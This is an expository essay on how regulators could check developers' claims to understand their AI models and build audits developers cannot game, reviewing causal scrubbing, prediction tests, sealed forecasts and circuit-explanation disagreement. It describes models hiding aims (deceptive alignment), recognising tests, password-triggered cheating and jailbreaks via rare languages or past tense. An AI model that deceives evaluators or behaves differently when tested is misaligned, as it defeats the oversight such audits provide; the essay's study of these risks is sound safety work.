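# Verifying a developer's claim to understand its AI model, and designing audits that developers cannot game

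## Claims of understanding and how an audit works

Developers of AI models often have to persuade other people that a model is safe to use. They may do so by making a claim of understanding, a statement that the developer knows what its model will do, or why the model does it, well enough for someone else to rely on. The developer may make this claim to a regulator, the public body that decides whether and on what terms the developer can offer the model. To check the claim, the regulator can ask for an audit, an examination of the model, or of claims about it, by someone other than the team that built it. But a developer who knows the test can prepare for it, and this can lead to gaming. Gaming means doing well on a test without having the property that the test should measure, whether or not anyone intends it.

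Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it knows why its language model refuses dangerous requests. Its engineers have found a signal inside the model that rises when a request is harmful, and they say the model refuses whenever the signal passes a certain level. They also offer a test of 500 requests, half of them dangerous. The model refuses every dangerous request and answers the others, and the signal separates the two groups without error. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the developer chose the requests and could have adjusted the model or the explanation to fit them. Even if the team was scrupulous, the 500 requests it has worked with for months are a poor sample of what strangers will type.

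In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to describe how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. The model replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination. But when a user asked for an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored, it wrote one. The researchers found that they could make the model's stated rules and behaviour match either by training it to state rules that fit its behaviour or by training it to follow the rules it stated. Someone who sees only the resulting match cannot tell whether the developer changed the rules or the behaviour, or whether the match extends beyond the requests used to produce it.

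### How a model learns to refuse

The developer in the example cannot settle the matter by pointing to a line of code, because nobody wrote one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models are made. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights as the model processes an enormous body of text, typically so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower material. It may supply examples of good answers, and it may use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the rest.

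A model learns to refuse harmful requests largely during post-training. The developer chooses the examples and the rewards, and training turns them into billions or trillions of numbers, none of which is a rule about poisons that an inspector could read. The model may also learn to refuse a narrower range of requests than the developer intended. Bengio and colleagues note that users have got past safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

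Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher records the model's activations, meaning how strongly each unit responds to an input, and looks for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour. The researcher then changes the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes too. Some researchers also look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they believe produces the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues caution that these techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when misused. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that most methods also need the model's weights and activations. An examiner who has these has white-box access, while one who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access.

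The data matter as much as the access. The algorithm uses training data to adjust the model's weights, and test data are used to measure the result. If test items or their answers get into the training data, the model may reproduce material from its training. Researchers call this contamination. The usual protection is to hold some data back from training. Pres and colleagues trained on 756 requests and then tested on 84 others of the same kinds. They also kept two whole categories, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, out of training, which is a harder test of whether the training generalizes. In their experiment, however, the same people held both the training and the test data. A regulator needs a held-out test set that the developer does not see until it has finalized its model or its claim.

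### Behaviour, prediction and mechanism

A developer who says "We know why the model refuses" can be making any of three claims. A behaviour claim is that the model acts well on tested inputs. A prediction claim is that the developer can tell what the model will do on untested inputs. A mechanism claim is that the developer knows which internal parts produce the refusals and how. People often treat these as the same claim, although each needs its own evidence.

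A behaviour claim requires the least evidence, only a record of the test and some assurance that the model tested is the model in use, but it also provides the least information. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. A regulator could not have learned of the change from a truthful report of those scores.

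For a prediction claim, the developer should first commit to its explanation. Someone else then draws new inputs, a third party uses the explanation to forecast what the model will do, and the auditor compares forecast with outcome. There has to be a second set of forecasts made without the explanation, since anyone can guess that a model will refuse to explain bomb-making. Pres and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account:

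gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If unaided forecasts are right 80% of the time and aided ones 90%, the explanation has removed half of the errors, for a gain of 0.5. The researchers had Google's Gemini forecast Llama's response to 400 requests near the border between harmful and harmless. Llama's original rules gave a gain of −0.09, so Gemini did slightly better without them. After Llama was trained on the rules, the gain was 0.81. In a separate check, Gemini read the rules and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were true. Llama refused 36% of them before the training and 92% after.

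That is good evidence for a prediction claim about ordinary requests, but not for one about requests from people trying to break the model, which the researchers did not test. They also expect their method to miss rare behaviours. Without intervention, the training tended to produce a model that reported the same principle, "be safe", for every situation. That answer succeeds in training because it is hard to contradict, but it doesn't help predict which requests the model will refuse.

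A high forecasting score can also mislead because the forecaster may not be using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast the outputs of text classifiers, programs that sort passages into categories such as the writer's emotion. They chose passages so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a forecaster who always gave the true category would score 0.5. On several datasets, the forecasters scored above 0.7 without any explanation, given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They could do that only by matching at least two-fifths of the classifier's mistakes. When the team replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", a sham explanation that merely revealed the hidden name did better than every genuine method. Explanations brought small gains in most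 of the comparisons, so the experiments do not prove that forecasters ignored them. But they do show that a forecasting test needs an empty explanation as a control, and many cases in which the model does something that a sensible person who didn't know the model would not expect.

Testing a claim about mechanism requires intervening on the model. Orgad and colleagues list criteria that apply easily to the developer's signal. Raising the signal should make the model refuse a harmless request, and suppressing it should make the model answer a dangerous one (faithfulness). The same should hold when the wording or setting changes (generalisation). Unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, should not change (specificity).

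Research on refusal shows how an account can do well on such tests and still fall short. Earlier researchers had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, meaning one pattern across its units. Removing the pattern made models refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of refusals, including those where a request is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and found that different kinds correspond to different directions. They call the single-direction account "incomplete". Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, so the intervention that seemed to confirm one explanation would have confirmed several others about as well.

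None of the three claims guarantees the others. Long experience may let a developer forecast refusals without knowing the mechanism, and a developer who has found a real mechanism may still be unable to forecast them, because other parts of the model also affect the outcome. In all three cases the regulator sees only the result of a test, so a claim of understanding is only as good as its test. Some researchers have therefore proposed evaluating the developer's understanding as well as the model. Orgad and colleagues frame the question for regulation as whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when outsiders have limited access to a proprietary model. They judge this "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so limited access cannot be the only obstacle.

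### The steps of an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because auditors can learn little about a riskier model in internal use from a well-behaved flagship model. Auditing a single claim involves much the same steps, and the developer can learn something about the test at each one.

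Whether an audit is legally required or voluntary, the parties first agree on its scope, meaning which model, risks and claims the auditor will examine. At present they mostly do this in confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and developers have considerable influence over timing, scope and publication. A developer that has negotiated the scope knows what kind of task to expect. In the refusal case, it might learn that the auditor will ask about chemical weapons, in English, in single messages. It could then train the model on such requests without having seen any of the test items. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope also makes it possible to meet a commitment technically while leaving the serious risk unexamined.

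Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, which differ partly in how much access auditors have. The lowest takes weeks or a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors get black-box access to several versions of the model and some internal information, which can reveal glaring failures but not intentional concealment. The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It adds partial access to the model's internals, interviews with staff and a check that the audited model is the one the public gets. The third level includes full white-box access, and the fourth aims to detect determined deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible yet. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, so they could test a behaviour claim or a prediction claim about refusals, but not the developer's claim about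 a signal inside the model.

The form of access also affects whether the developer sees the auditor's questions. When an auditor tests a model through the developer's own service, the developer can store the questions and train on them later. If it recognises the auditor's account, it can also give the auditor different answers from those that users get. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test items without the auditor's consent. They also want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer can't watch or influence the test. Such a promise offers little protection unless the auditor can detect a breach, so they suggest planting marked items in the test set, which could later reveal that a model has trained on it. Even if the developer never sees the questions, the model itself may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio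 and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Scoring is part of the test. Someone, often another language model, has to decide whether a reply that opens with a warning and then gives half the recipe counts as a refusal. When Pres and colleagues trained Llama's behaviour to match its rules, the judge was a panel of Llama instances, each reasoning from a different ethical theory. The panel's scores showed a closer match after training. But when Gemini read the rules and wrote requests that Llama ought to refuse, Llama refused only 62% of them. The researchers suggest that the rules were still vague and that different models interpreted them differently. A developer who knows the judge can fit its model to that judge's interpretation in the same way, without intending to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria before the results come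 in, which stops either side from changing the pass mark afterwards. However, a developer that sees the criteria early can also tailor its model to them.

The audit ends with a report, which should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. Brundage and colleagues want enough documentation for a second auditor to repeat the work, except for techniques unique to the auditor. Documentation that detailed would help the next developer prepare for its audit if it became public. They would let outsiders see a redacted version.

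Evaluation reports now usually describe what was tested, but they tend to leave out how the evaluators were chosen and how much access they had to the model, which readers need to know to judge whether the test was sound. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. Descriptions of what the evaluators tested averaged 1.25. Descriptions of their access and resources averaged 0.35, and descriptions of how they were chosen and paid averaged 0.15.

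## What would show that a developer understands a model

Most safety tests examine how a model behaves. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that examiners should assess the developer as well. He distinguished a model's abilities from its aims. If a model hides an ability, such as writing malware, examiners can train it on malware tasks, which will push it to use whatever skill it has. No similar method reveals hidden aims. A model that only pretends to share its developer's aims already behaves well in training, so there is nothing for the training to correct.

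Hubinger worried about a model that tries to deceive its examiners, either because it has aims of its own or because it is imitating what such a model would do. Examiners would then have to outwit a capable opponent. Preventing deception might be easier than detecting it, because a developer who found a training method that never produces such a model would have no opponent to outwit. But if society adopted behavioural tests early and treated passing them as proof of safety, developers would have little reason to work on prevention.

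He concluded that an evaluation should test whether developers understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". He would keep behavioural tests, partly to measure capability, and require developers of more capable models to show more understanding. The argument is most persuasive to people who think models may come to hide their aims, but part of it holds without that assumption. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests, and if a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

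Hubinger set out two requirements for a test but had no finished test to offer. First, the standard should not favour any particular method, because methods change quickly and developers will more readily accept a standard that leaves them a choice. A good argument that the training process could not have produced a deceptive model should count, as should a map of the model's circuits. Second, the standard should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. He doubted that anyone had yet understood a model that well, so there was no example to copy. He also found fault with each existing candidate for a test. In auditing games, for example, examiners search models for planted behaviours, which he thought tested the examiners' tools more than anyone's understanding of a particular model.

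### Causal scrubbing

The most formal candidate was causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022 as a way to test explanations of a model's internal workings. *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a small model that takes a list of numbers. A researcher proposes that part A of the model checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D combines the two checks. Under this explanation, the third number and part C are irrelevant.

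If the explanation is right, some parts of the model's activity should be interchangeable. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so part A's activity on one list should work equally well on the other. Part C's activity could come from any list. A program makes as many of these swaps at once as the explanation allows, then measures how well the model still performs. A score of 100% means the model does as well as before, and 0% means it does no better than if someone had shuffled the right answers. Redwood preferred swapping to setting a part's activity to zero, because zeros can put the model into a state it never enters in normal use.

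Redwood's tests of the method show that it can expose gaps in an explanation that sounds convincing. The team first tried it on a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial versions of the team's explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance. The full version recovered 72%, because each added detail permitted more swaps and so more chances to be wrong. The team also tested the usual account of induction, a language model's habit of continuing a sequence that it has seen earlier in the text. A simple version of that account recovered only 35%, which rose to 86% after the researchers added further routes by which information could travel through the model.

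Hubinger objected that causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation includes enough of the model, but not whether it leaves out what is unnecessary. A developer could declare that every detail of every part of the model matters. The program could then make no swaps, so the model would run unchanged and the explanation would get a perfect score while giving no insight into the model. He also thought the method was too restrictive about the form of an explanation, which conflicts with his first requirement.

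Redwood had deliberately left the first problem open. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* notes that researchers prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but puts defining that preference out of scope. In a reply to Hubinger, the team described two changes it was trying. One was a penalty on large explanations, measured by how many dimensions of the model's internal signal they use. The other was an adversary that restores parts of the model the explanation leaves out. The explanation fails if this noticeably changes the model's predictions. Together, these changes would penalize the explanation that "everything matters." A regulator would still have to decide how much extra size a higher score is worth, and nobody has proposed a principled way to do so.

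Causal scrubbing also cannot show which of two features a part of the model detects if those features always occur together in the data. It can miss parts that only suppress another part. Complicated explanations require far more computation to test because the number of paths through the model grows exponentially, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests of an explanation.

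A few months after publication, a member of the Redwood team wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that scores 50% might be mostly right but lack some minor factors, or it might be basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and Redwood gave up interpretability research. He now recommends judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with some practical task. Others have used causal scrubbing successfully on very small models, but results on larger ones have not improved much. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and researchers rarely find one that is small, necessary and sufficient.

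The unexplained remainder could contain a dangerous behaviour, and even a score close to 100% would not rule one out, because causal scrubbing averages over a set of inputs. If a model does something dangerous on one input in 100,000, an explanation that is wrong about only those inputs is still right 99.999% of the time. Hubinger therefore wanted tests of understanding to give worst-case guarantees, which cover every input, rather than average-case guarantees over some narrow range. Otherwise, he argued, a regulator is in much the same position as with behavioural tests. Running causal scrubbing over the model's entire training data would help, but he was not sure it would solve the problem.

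### Turner's proposal to ban unpredictable models

Prediction tests can be run without deciding what form an explanation should take. In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), the researcher Alex Turner proposed a very strict one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Turner wanted developers to forecast these probabilities for hundreds of prompts supplied by the government. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", a developer might forecast a 4% chance of "unlocked" and a 1.5% chance of "achieved".

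The developer could not run the model while making its forecasts, or use other AI systems to help unless it could forecast their outputs to the same standard. The government would average the errors over all the prompts, compare the result with a fixed tolerance, and write new prompts for every attempt. Turner thought this would make unpredictable models costly to build. It would also test the common claim that a new model is only a slightly adjusted version of an approved one, since a developer who understood the adjustment should still be able to forecast the new model's outputs. He admitted the standard might be too strict. Developers probably could not meet it without serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

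Hubinger had already raised two doubts about tests of this kind. First, a developer that can forecast the behaviour a regulator is able to test may not be able to forecast the behaviour the regulator worries about, some of which is impossible to test. The standard example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, which examiners cannot show it because they cannot factor the number. Second, a developer could forecast well without understanding why its model behaves as it does. It could study the web text that the model has learned to imitate, or train a similar model and observe what that one does.

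Turner replied that his rule about helpers excluded the similar model. He also expected that a developer could not forecast exact probabilities across many prompts without at least implicitly modelling the AI's internals. Hubinger answered with the extreme case of a superintelligent model that has a hidden goal and predicts web text almost perfectly while it waits for an opportunity to act on that goal. A developer would need only a good account of web text to forecast its output, and the forecasts would be accurate until the model acted. Turner accepted that passing his test should not be enough to approve a model, but he still valued it as one test among several. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the proposal, saying that he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the scenario in which a model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue its own aims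 later.

Anyone who shares Turner's later view can set the extreme case aside, but the point about similar models remains because it does not depend on hidden aims. Turner's best answer may be a variant he mentioned in passing, in which the developer forecasts what the model will do after someone alters its internal activity, for example by switching off some of its components. Statistics about web text would not be enough for this forecast, and a similar model would help only if its internal parts worked the same way.

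Readers of the proposal also pointed out that a developer could cheat by training a model to act very simply unless the prompt begins with a secret password, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A developer could also pass by correctly forecasting that its model will do harm, so a regulator would have to judge separately whether the forecast behaviour is acceptable.

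### Sealed predictions and the baseline

Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes a test that a regulator could run more easily. The developer submits its model and the results of its own evaluations. The regulator then prepares new evaluations of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The developer reads a description of them in a monitored setting, where it cannot run the model, and predicts yes or no for whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator runs the evaluations and checks the predictions against the results. Chan suggests comparing the developer's score with that of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

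An invented example shows why that comparison matters. A developer predicts whether its model will refuse each of 200 prompts that it has never seen before and cannot run, then seals its predictions. When the regulator opens them, 180 (90%) are right. The regulator also asked for predictions from an outsider who has never used the model. The outsider ran the prompts on a similar model from another company, used the results as predictions, and got 178 (89%) right.

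With another 200 prompts, both scores would have come out a little differently. The standard error measures how much a score varies in this way:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.02, or about two percentage points

The developer's lead is half that. Since both answered the same prompts, the regulator can make a sharper comparison by looking only at those where their answers differed. If there were 20 of these, and the developer was right on 11 and the outsider on 9, the split would be more even than 20 coin tosses often produce. If the two kept differing on a tenth of the prompts, the regulator would need about 4,000 prompts for a one-point lead to be twice its standard error. So the 90% doesn't show special understanding. The model may be an ordinary one whose refusals are easy to guess for anyone with a comparable model.

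The developer's 90% would have been impressive if the outsider had scored 60%. Pres and colleagues calculate a gain, which is the share of the baseline's errors that the developer removes. With the outsider's score as the baseline, the gain would have been 0.75 if the outsider had scored 60%, but the outsider scored 89%, so the gain is 0.09.

Secrecy and the baseline guard against different mistakes. Because the developer sealed its answers before it could try the prompts, the regulator knows that the developer did not look up the results or adjust the model to match its answers. Secret prompts can still be easy, and the baseline shows when they are. But the baseline is useless without secrecy, since a developer that had already run the prompts would beat any outsider.

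A developer claiming special understanding should have to beat an outsider who can consult a similar model. Chan's control group could guess the obvious refusals but has no such model, so a developer could beat it by consulting one, which is the shortcut Hubinger described. The regulator could make the test more informative by choosing prompts on which existing models disagree, because copying any one of them would then often give the wrong answer.

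Chan acknowledges that perhaps nobody can predict evaluation results well, in which case the test would not separate good developers from bad ones. The regulator might also learn more by spending the money on further evaluations. Chan adds that a developer's underestimating its model's dangerous abilities may do more harm than overestimating them, but if the regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will overestimate to be safe. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself.

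### Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

Researchers who study explanations now often compare forecasts of a model's behavior made with and without them, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models of the same design as the original to imitate it, one with explanations and one without, and calculates the difference in their accuracy. Such experiments have had mixed results, and explanations have helped less than one might expect.

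A model's explanations of its own answers seem to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to guess GPT-4's next answer. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation from GPT-4 and 63.4% of the time with one. The difference is 14 guesses out of 700, about what chance alone might produce. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up. An official who reads a developer's explanation could likewise become surer of what the model will do but hardly better at predicting it.

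Language models make better use of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and blood pressure. Five other models tried to predict a tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without that model's explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the forecasting errors, depending on the model, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five forecasters. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

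Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In the five model families they compared, the models' own explanations removed 30–36% of the errors and the substitutes removed 28–33%. The researchers take the difference as a sign that a model's explanations contain information about itself that another model's do not. The similarity matters more to a regulator, because nearly all of the benefit came from explanations by models that had no access to the one being explained.

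These experiments tested explanations that models gave of themselves. A developer's claim of understanding would more likely rely on interpretability tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. The researchers first collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary use and looked for the causes by editing prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma model stated in 26 of 30 attempts that a function called randomNum would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

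The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also consult a tool that reads the model's internal activity. One tool breaks the activity into labelled features, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third answers questions about it. None of them improved Claude's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the forecasts, and after attempts to improve how the forecaster used the tools. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The ordinary-language descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

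This is evidence against three tools, not against interpretability as a whole. The forecaster could read the model's activity but could not change it, and a test of mechanism would require changing it. The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier studies of models with planted behaviours, perhaps because a planted behaviour stands out. Anthropic uses such tools in its model safety reports. In a summary on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims that rest on the tools as only suggestive. They add that most of the case studies in those reports include no comparison with what a reader could learn from the transcript.

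The same study bears on Hubinger's point about similar models. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same kind of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have a small advantage in explaining themselves, and the two experiments differ too much to say which is right. In both, an outsider with good data on a model's behaviour did about as well as the model itself. A developer with such data could pass a prediction test without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

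Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure, too, is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Statistics can help predict some rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce a bad output, then uses the riskiest prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A regulator could use such forecasts to decide how widely a developer may release a model. But a developer can make them without explaining why the model fails, and they cannot predict a failure that depends on a kind of prompt missing from the sample.

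### Removing training data and explaining past failures

In comments below his essay, Hubinger suggested two more tests. In the first, a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its faults) discovers an unwanted behaviour, and the developer must get rid of it only by removing data from the training set. Developers usually fix such behaviour by training the model on examples of the right behaviour, which requires little insight. Passing the test would show that the developer knows something about what the model learns from each piece of data.

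One reader objected that training a leading model even once costs about as much as any institution can afford. Hubinger agreed that the test was too expensive to carry out literally. He expected that someone could find a good approximation but did not have one, and he was unsure whether passing would be necessary or sufficient for understanding. A developer could also pass crudely by deleting every text about chemistry, which might well stop a model from giving out recipes for poison but would also remove most of its knowledge of chemistry. A regulator would have to limit how much else in the model could change, and compare the developer's choice of data with the results of a simple keyword search.

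The other suggestion was to have developers explain failures after they happen. Hubinger thought this might be acceptable if AI advanced slowly enough. A developer that could say exactly why every past failure occurred would have met a demanding standard, perhaps demanding enough to prevent a catastrophe. He recognised that the approach would no longer work once a single failure could be irreparable.

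A plausible explanation is also easier to find once the failure is known. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to explain a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the researchers traced this to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The explanations may well be correct, but these cases don't show that anyone needed to look inside the model to find them.

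When a developer explains why a failure happened, a regulator could ask it to name a change to the prompt that would have prevented the failure and a similar-looking change that would not have. If the explanation is right, the developer should be able to name both, and someone else can then test them. The Gemma investigation worked this way, and each investigation of its kind cost only one or two dollars in model usage fees. This check is feasible for any failure that a prompt can reproduce, but not for failures that nobody can trigger on demand.

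### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) similarly proposes three standards for claims in interpretability research generally. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated studies find the same mechanism, including on inputs unlike the original ones. It is predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do under untested conditions.

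These standards help explain the flaws in some of the candidate tests. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the claim that every part of a model matters, because that claim permits no swap that could prove it wrong. Turner's forecasts are predictive and easy to falsify, but checking them tests a list of probabilities and may never involve the developer's account of why the model produces them. An explanation of a past failure meets none of the standards until the developer says what else should be true if the explanation is correct.

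Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation model to show why one standard is not enough. The model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and researchers find a unit inside it that is active whenever this happens. The unit may show that the model assumes doctors are men, or it could just be responding to men. If the doctors and the men in the data are all the same people, causal scrubbing cannot tell the two explanations apart, for the reason Redwood gave about features that always occur together. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor would tell them apart, because the two explanations predict different results.

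The paper compares four families of interpretability methods with the three standards, and none meets them all. Maps of which words a model attends to meet none. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features, fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which reach their answers through concepts chosen by human experts, produce falsifiable claims but not predictive ones. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to read some property from a model's activity. It is the only family the paper rates as fully reproducible, and it gets a "maybe" for falsifiability and for prediction. A signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, like the one in the opening example about refusals, is much like a probe. To make a predictive claim about it, the developer would have to state in advance which unfamiliar requests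 will raise the signal and what the model will do when someone suppresses it.

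## Whether a filed explanation can be checked

Many of these tests need the developer to cooperate by making forecasts or naming the change to a prompt that would have prevented a failure. A regulator may instead receive a written explanation, such as in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The regulator then needs to know whether a second competent analyst would have given the same explanation, and whether anyone can verify it by calculation.

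### Would a second analyst agree?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often analysts would agree if each made different but defensible choices. The explanations were circuits for how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Interpretability researchers have studied this task closely, so the tools for it are relatively mature.

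An analyst looking for the circuit has to make several decisions that the research literature leaves open. Mahale varied seven of them:

- the formula that ranks the model's connections by importance
- what to put in place of a connection's signal when removing it
- which altered sentences supply the replacement signals
- how to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour
- the threshold that determines how large the circuit has to be
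- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Together they made 18,480 specifications, each a full set of choices. One of the seven ranking formulas crashed in the software library Mahale used, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a developer might file, naming the layers where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

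Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five conclude that the early layers produce the behaviour, three choose the late layers and two the middle ones. Ten analysts make 45 pairs. The first group contains 10 pairs that agree, the second 3 and the third 1, so:

flip rate = 1 − (10 + 3 + 1) ÷ 45 ≈ 0.69

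The commonest claim has a share of 50%, but two analysts picked at random would disagree more than two-thirds of the time.

In the real study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, with a share of 41.1%, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers produced it. A regulator could therefore receive two contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task, both from analysts who had followed published methods.

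Mahale proposes a criterion for when a developer may file such a claim. The developer lists every choice a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and runs it on every combination of those choices. It may file the most common claim only if that claim's share of the results is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. For GPT-2, that share was 41.1%, which is too low for tolerances of 5%, 10% or 20%, where the thresholds are 95%, 90% and 80%. Even the vaguest claim Mahale tried, which had only two possible versions, reached just 72.9%.

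Standardising any single choice of method would still leave most pairs in disagreement. The flip rate would be 59.4% if every analyst used the same measure of success, and above 70% if they standardised any other single choice. Circuit size matters more. The flip rate fell to 27.1% when Mahale removed size from the claim, so that it named only the layers, and compared only circuits of equal size. This figure is fairer because much of the original disagreement came from thresholds that selected circuits of very different sizes.

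The circuits found by the software were not arbitrary: with the original claims and equal sizes, they disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits drawn at random. But they were different mechanisms, rather than one mechanism described in different ways. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections. Two circuits were typically both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected of two unrelated circuits with the same overall accuracy.

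Mahale did this work alone, on one small model and one task. More than half of the 7,561 claims came from a single measure of success, because most circuits failed the threshold under the other three. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not carried it out when the paper appeared in August 2026. Larger models have more places where a behaviour could be located, and nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the flip rate.

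A developer could also game the criterion, because it measures agreement, not truth. The developer writes the list of defensible choices and could increase agreement by keeping the list short or the claim vague. In an extreme case from Mahale's data, all 2,067 circuits that contained 10,000 of the model's connections, almost a third of the total, led to the same claim. A developer that considered only circuits of that size would pass easily, but random circuits of that size also agreed with one another perfectly. A regulator that adopted the criterion would have to write the list of choices itself and require the comparison with random circuits.

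### Why several explanations can fit

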